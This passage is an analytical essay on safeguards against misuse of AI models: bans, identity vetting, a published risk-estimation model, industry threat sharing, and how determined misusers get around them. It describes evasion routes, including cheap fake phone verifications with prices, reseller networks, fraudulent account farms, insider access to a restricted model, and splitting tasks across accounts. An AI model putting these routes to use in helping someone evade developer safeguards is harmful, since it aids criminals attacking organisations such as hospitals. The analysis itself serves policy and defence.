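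A delay of ten requests is also short, since an AI agent can send that many in a minute. A careful human review may take two days, and a misuser sending 50 requests a day would have sent 100 by then. If the developer blocked none of them, the misuser would finish the work on the first account before the ban.

The formula assumes that *q* stays the same, but it will change. Misusers learn which wordings get through, and each new account has no history for the detector to use. But a developer that recognises the replacement account, perhaps by its payment card, can ban it before the misuser gets anything from it.

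A ban also cannot take back the answers already given. Someone who needs 50 answers and gives up after 30 keeps those 30. This may not matter much for an exploit, because an incomplete exploit does not work. But 30 steps of a laboratory protocol could save the misuser months, and the rest might be in a textbook.

### From the cost of bans to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use such burdens to estimate risk. Its hypothetical developer temporarily suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then bans the account. In egregious cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account.

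The developer measures bans separately from its other safeguards. If it kept banning its red team, the testers would spend their time getting new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. The procedure is:

1. In the main evaluation, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The system does not ban them. It tells them when it would have done so and adds a penalty to the time they have spent.
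2. In a separate "ban evaluation", another team tries to get past the identity checks. The time this takes sets the size of the penalty. Experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team cannot try, such as using a stolen identity.
3. The developer combines the results into *E*(*r*), the time someone needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

It then estimates the expected harm per year:

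risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time misusers are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time a misuser needs to reach a given chance of success. At *Q* requests a day, progress that requires *r* requests takes *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model, and safeguards add a delay of *E*(*r*) days, for a total of *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*). The harm attributable to the model is the risk with the protected model minus the risk if nobody had released it.

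In an invented example, a misuser needs 50 answers and could get five a day from an unprotected model, so the project would take ten days. Finding jailbreaks adds 15 days. The misuser also loses 12.5 accounts, and replacing each takes two days, which adds another 25. The project now takes 50 days, so anyone willing to work on it for only a month gives up.

Clymer and colleagues also allow for delay, giving the developer a month to repair its safeguards or restrict access after it sees risk heading for the limit. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak, one that works on any question, suddenly defeats the safeguards. Risk then takes three months to pass the limit, so responding within a month is fast enough. The month is an arbitrary choice, and it would be far too long if someone could cause large-scale harm within days. To account for late bans as well, the developer would have to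 wait as long to penalise its testers as the real system takes to ban users. Penalising testers at once would overstate the protection bans give.

The estimate rests on six assumptions:

- An attempt succeeds only if it takes at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
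- Misusers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- They make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose its figures so that the errors overstate the risk. That argument is least convincing for the independence assumption, because if one person finds a reliable way past the identity checks and sells it, bans become easier for everybody to get around at once. The model also covers only novices with less than $30,000, which leaves out the state-backed groups in Google's threat reports.

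They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say the argument is difficult to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. They leave fast-moving threats for future work. The argument therefore suits a biological attack better than extortion carried out in a single afternoon, though bans cause little delay if the attacker needs only a few answers. The method still improves on the usual practice of listing bans among the safeguards without saying what they contribute, because it gives a developer something to measure.

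### Sharing signals between companies

A banned user, like a rejected applicant, can go to another developer. The main channel for warning other companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and flaws in their safeguards. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies in the pilot.

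The agreement could cover some of what a developer learns from a ban. Its definition of "threats" includes potential threat actors and technical indicators of an attack, and recipients may use this information to profile threat actors and improve their monitoring. But the definition concerns attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or manipulate them. That seems to include a hacker who jailbreaks Gemini, though it is less clear whether it includes an extortionist who gets an exploit by asking a series of innocent-looking questions, since nothing they did to the model was unusual.

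Some evidence suggests that the channel works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and had used them to improve their safeguards. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions that it has also notified researchers at other member firms about OpenAI's threat reports. None of these sources reports how many warnings led a second company to close an account, or describes a common list of banned users.

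Such a list could raise legal problems. The Forum had to design its system to comply with competition law, and it warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or legal liability. A shared list would also spread mistakes. A researcher wrongly banned by Google can still use Claude or ChatGPT today, but might lose access to those too if the companies copied each other's bans. Jailbreaks and the addresses of malware servers are safer to share, because each company can check them against its own records before it acts. Companies should share names only after a person has reviewed the case, and only if the user has a way to get a mistake corrected at every company that received it.

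## How far determined misusers can get around these safeguards

Vetting, account-level detection and bans work best when each person has one account, only the approved person uses it, any harm is visible within that account, and nobody else offers the same capability. Determined misusers can undermine all four conditions. The cost ranges from about ten cents for a fake phone verification to the much larger expense of stealing a model's weights.

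### One person with many accounts

Many online services try to stop people from opening extra accounts by texting a code to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what sellers charge to supply such codes for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. These are the average prices for the year to July 2025:

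| Country | Price of one fake verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

In The Jerusalem Post, Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial". They make bans cheap to survive. In the earlier example of a misuser who needs 50 answers, these would be the costs of replacing the banned accounts:

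| Share of harmful requests caught | Accounts lost | At the UK price | At the US price | At the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 | $1.25 | $3.25 | $62 |
| 90% | 450 | $45 | $117 | $2,200 |
| 99% | 4,950 | $495 | $1,290 | $24,400 |

The true costs are higher, because some of the codes do not work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one big seller and over 90% of the time with codes from another. At the US price and the 21% success rate, 450 accounts would cost about $560, which is still very little for an extortionist, whose time may matter more than the money.

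The price differences between countries are more encouraging for defenders. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, so a government can make fake accounts more expensive without help from AI developers. However, a misuser can often buy a number from a cheaper country, unless they want to pass as a local on WhatsApp, which shows phone numbers to other users. WhatsApp verifications cost $1.02 on average, compared with $0.10 for Instagram.

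The index covers only the phone check. If a developer also asks for an identity document, as OpenAI does for some customers, the misuser needs a false document or an accomplice for each new account. That should cost much more than 26 cents, but the index does not include that price.

#### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that well-funded organisations can run thousands of fraudulent accounts. It describes three campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account.

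The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic detected the largest campaign, MiniMax's, while it was still active and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The campaign made over 13 million exchanges in total. Detection at that stage can still be useful against a competitor that needs millions of answers, but it would be far too late against someone who needs 50.

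These campaigns are strong evidence that one organisation can hold thousands of accounts, but weaker evidence that it could use them to build weapons, because the individual prompts looked harmless and gave a classifier for dangerous content little to detect. Requests for working exploits would probably have been detected sooner.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The virology student and the independent security researcher from the earlier examples would probably use the same routes. A developer that makes access easier for people without a large institution behind them also makes it easier for impostors.

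### Someone else behind an approved account

Even a genuine identity check shows only who opened the account, and someone else may be using it.

Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT, whose developers ban their use in China. The sellers advertise openly and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. A developer that checks such an account learns about the person who registered it but nothing about the customers. The account's history also mixes many people's requests, which makes it much less useful for detecting misuse.

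Other sellers offer access at prices no honest reseller could match. A Chinese report, 龙玥's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (2026), relays an interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group. It describes underground markets that offer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account, so the seller absorbs most of the loss and the misuser loses only a little time.

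Thieves also break into companies' cloud accounts to use AI at the owners' expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. A sudden large bill gives the victim a reason to investigate, but someone who takes over the hospital engineer's account to ask a few dozen questions might not raise the bill noticeably.

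Attackers do use resold access. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). In its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC partly attributes the rise to attack software that people combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It does not separate the two, so it is unclear how much resellers contributed.

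#### What buyers of resold access receive

People who buy access through "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models without regional restrictions, cannot be sure they are getting the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services and tested three in depth. Of the 24 endpoints they checked, 11 failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised, and another three differed substantially from the official version.

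Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the three shadow services. On safety tests, some endpoints gave less harmful output than the official models, and others gave nearly twice as much. An extortionist who buys access this way may therefore get a weaker model, or one that refuses fewer requests. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

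This unreliability inconveniences criminals, but developers should not count on it as a safeguard, because a buyer can try several sellers and stay with one whose model works.

#### The unauthorised use of Mythos

A resold ordinary account normally comes with the public version's safeguards, so it does not give a misuser the access that vetting is supposed to protect. The most relevant test is whether outsiders can gain access to a restricted model.

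In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* says the aim was to give them a head start in fixing flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

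*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had no indication that the activity extended further. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access.

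David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The earlier calculation for Fairwind gave a similar result. In this case, though, the weak point was a contractor. A developer that vets only its customers therefore misses some of the people who can reach the model.

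The group kept its access for days at least, and a journalist's source made the breach public, though Anthropic may have noticed earlier and kept quiet. The group avoided attacking anything, which gave monitors little to detect, and a patient criminal could begin the same way.

Fairwind's resale ban and phishing-resistant logins should prevent most casual sharing. They would do less to stop a contractor with a valid login from showing the model to friends.

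### Harm spread across several accounts

A misuser may divide a harmful project among several accounts so that no single account reveals its purpose. Shah and colleagues draw a parallel with the US law against splitting bank transactions, under which prosecutors need not prove that the money came from crime. The parallel suggests that one response is to penalize the splitting itself.

A developer could copy this rule by banning people who split up a restricted task to avoid a permission check. It would then have to prove only that they evaded the check, not what they planned to do with the answers. But programmers also break large problems into small questions for legitimate reasons, and without strong evidence of intent to avoid the check, the rule would mostly catch them.

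The distillation campaigns show that a developer can sometimes find a project split across accounts by comparing them. Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. The volume made the campaigns easier to detect, since variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. A project that needs only 50 answers leaves no such pattern, so the developer would have to recognise it from the content.

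### The same ability from another model

A threat actor who downloads an open-weight model needs no account, so nobody checks their identity, records their questions or bans them. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. Vetted access can therefore delay the spread of a new ability, but not for long unless the developers of open models withhold it too.

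Even that delay makes little difference to much of cybercrime, because criminals can use last year's models to try thousands of known weaknesses on thousands of badly maintained servers. The NCSC found that the new attack tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but exploited no novel weaknesses and gave typical attackers no new capability.

The delay matters more for abilities that only the newest models have. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If no open model can find flaws of that kind, restricting access to Mythos keeps that ability from most attackers for a while.

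#### Google's rule on similar models

Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a release adds less risk if other companies' models already offer a similar ability. This is reasonable for a single release, because refusing to give an extortionist a working exploit protects a hospital very little if the extortionist can already get one from another company's chatbot.

The rule works less well when every developer follows it. The least careful company then sets the standard for the rest, since each later release seems to add almost nothing. But together these releases can make the ability cheaper, more reliable and easier to find, which matters for people who would never have sought out the first model. Developers could limit this problem by estimating the combined effect if all the leading developers made the same decision.

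Much also depends on what counts as a similar model. If a model produces a working exploit one time in ten, a patient criminal who can test each attempt may find it a good substitute, but someone who cannot tell which attempt works will find it a poor one. A commercial model that is prone to jailbreaks also differs from an open-weight model, because its developer can still improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

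### Individuals, criminal groups and states

An impulsive individual might be a student who is angry with a university and asks a chatbot how to take down its network. Refusals and a short wait for approval could be enough to stop the student, and having to give a real name might also be a deterrent. A resold account may cost only a few dollars, but the student would have to know where to buy one, trust the seller and still be angry when it arrived.

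The evidence on how well these safeguards work is mostly indirect. Google found in 2025 that even some government-backed hackers tried jailbreaks copied from the internet, and that these failed. An inexperienced person would probably do no better. But someone who gives up after a refusal rarely appears in a threat report, so developers cannot easily measure how much harm refusals prevent.

A skilled criminal group can buy accounts in bulk, replace them after bans and switch to an open model if the commercial ones become too troublesome. The NCSC's findings show that some attackers already have such options. Phone checks and bans will slow this group without stopping it. Hardware keys and named logins protect a restricted model better, because the group has to recruit an insider or take over a vetted employee's computer to get access.

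According to the NCSC, current attack tools create a lot of activity, which makes them easy for defenders to detect. The hospital may therefore notice an attack that the AI developer missed. The NCSC warns that future tools may create less of it.

State-backed groups have money, time and staff who face no risk of arrest at home. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude to carry out 80–90% of each operation. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but neither that restriction nor the model's safeguards kept the group out.

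Lindner concludes from the Mythos leak that China must have obtained the model too. This is plausible but unproven, because the forum group had help from an insider, so its success is weak evidence that others succeeded. But a state intelligence service could recruit its own insider or try to steal the weights. The developer's security matters more than its vetting against such an opponent. Monitoring can still reveal an operation and help its victims.

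| Threat actor | Likely to stop them | Likely only to slow them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individual | Refusals, real-name checks, waiting for approval | Bans, if they can find a reseller | Weak and mostly indirect |
| Skilled criminal group | Restricted models with strong logins, for some months | Phone checks, bans, public safeguards | Moderate: prices, resale markets, NCSC reports |
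| State service | Nothing reliably | Vetting, monitoring, security of the weights | Moderate: known operations, but few details of failed ones |

The categories overlap, since the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the attack tools the NCSC discusses. A state service will use a cheap public tool if it is good enough, and keep its insiders for targets that need them.

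### What delay can achieve

Defenders of these restrictions can accept most of this and reply that they never expected to keep everyone out. Even an imperfect barrier prevents some attacks while software makers fix flaws. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and an attacker who later gets a similar model cannot use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update.

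Software makers have been fixing flaws very quickly. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that major providers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This fits the defenders' argument but does not prove it, because attackers may have had enough old flaws to exploit.

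The value of a delay depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose that a fix becomes available on the first day of the delay, and that each remaining organisation is equally likely to install it on any given day. If the average wait is *τ* days, the share still exposed after a delay of *d* days is:

share still exposed = *e*^(−*d*/*τ*)

| Delay | Average wait of 30 days | Average wait of 120 days |
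|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with Argon | 65% | 90% |
| 90 days | 5% | 47% |
| 180 days | 0.2% | 22% |

A delay of 13 days protects few organisations in either case. A delay of three to six months, which may be closer to how far open models lag behind, would protect nearly everyone who updates monthly but leave many slow organisations exposed. These figures are invented, and they are too optimistic in assuming that defenders find every flaw on the first day. On these figures, helping hospitals install updates faster can help as much as a longer delay.

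The argument that more time helps defenders is weaker for the attacks the NCSC now sees most. Nearly all of them exploit familiar weaknesses that good security practice would prevent, and extra time does not help an organisation that has ignored a known flaw for three years.

### The burden on honest users

Restrictions can burden honest people more than misusers, because honest people obey them. Zhang and colleagues found that 187 academic papers had used shadow APIs, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of them. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where some official models are unavailable. They wanted a model for ordinary work, and some may have unknowingly published results from a different model from the one they thought they were using.

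This also makes misuse harder to detect. Researchers who cannot get official access buy it from the same kinds of resellers that serve copying campaigns and criminals, and their harmless requests help hide the harmful ones. If a developer shuts down a reseller's accounts, all of the reseller's customers lose access. Criminals may find a replacement the same day, while a researcher halfway through an experiment has to start again with another model.

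The objection is strongest against broad restrictions, such as excluding whole countries or vetting everyone who wants a chatbot, and weaker against a check that applies only to dangerous abilities. An honest security engineer goes through such a check once, but a misuser who keeps losing accounts has to pass it again for each new one. If each check takes an hour, the engineer spends one hour and a misuser who needs 450 accounts spends 450 hours.

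Resellers weaken this advantage by opening accounts in bulk and spreading the cost over many customers. A developer can recover some of the advantage by tying access to a physical key, a named person and a particular project, which are harder to resell than a password. But each extra condition excludes some honest applicants, such as independent researchers.

### Whether the remaining routes cost enough

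The last of the five premises behind vetted access, that the remaining routes cost more than threat actors will pay, is false for ordinary accounts. A few hundred dollars can buy hundreds of phone verifications, and any criminal who expects a large ransom will pay that. The hypothetical novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, with a budget of just under $30,000, could buy about 115,000 verifications at the US price.

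Restricted models are harder to reach, but the evidence on how much harder is poor. The price lists cover ordinary accounts. In the Mythos case, access seems to have depended on knowing an insider, and money may not have been involved. A developer could learn more by paying testers to get into its vetted programme by any legal means and recording how long they took, much as Clymer and colleagues suggest for bans.

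The premise is most convincing for opportunists, who will not spend much money or time or take much personal risk. It holds for some criminal groups as long as the restricted model can do something valuable that open models cannot, and that advantage may last only months. State services will often be willing to commit whatever money and time the remaining routes require, and to accept the risks.

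A barrier that lasts only months is more useful against some dangers than others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use those months to fix flaws. Vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen take much longer to prepare, so the barrier around dangerous biological help has to last longer. A single open-weight model that can give the same help could end that barrier permanently, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.
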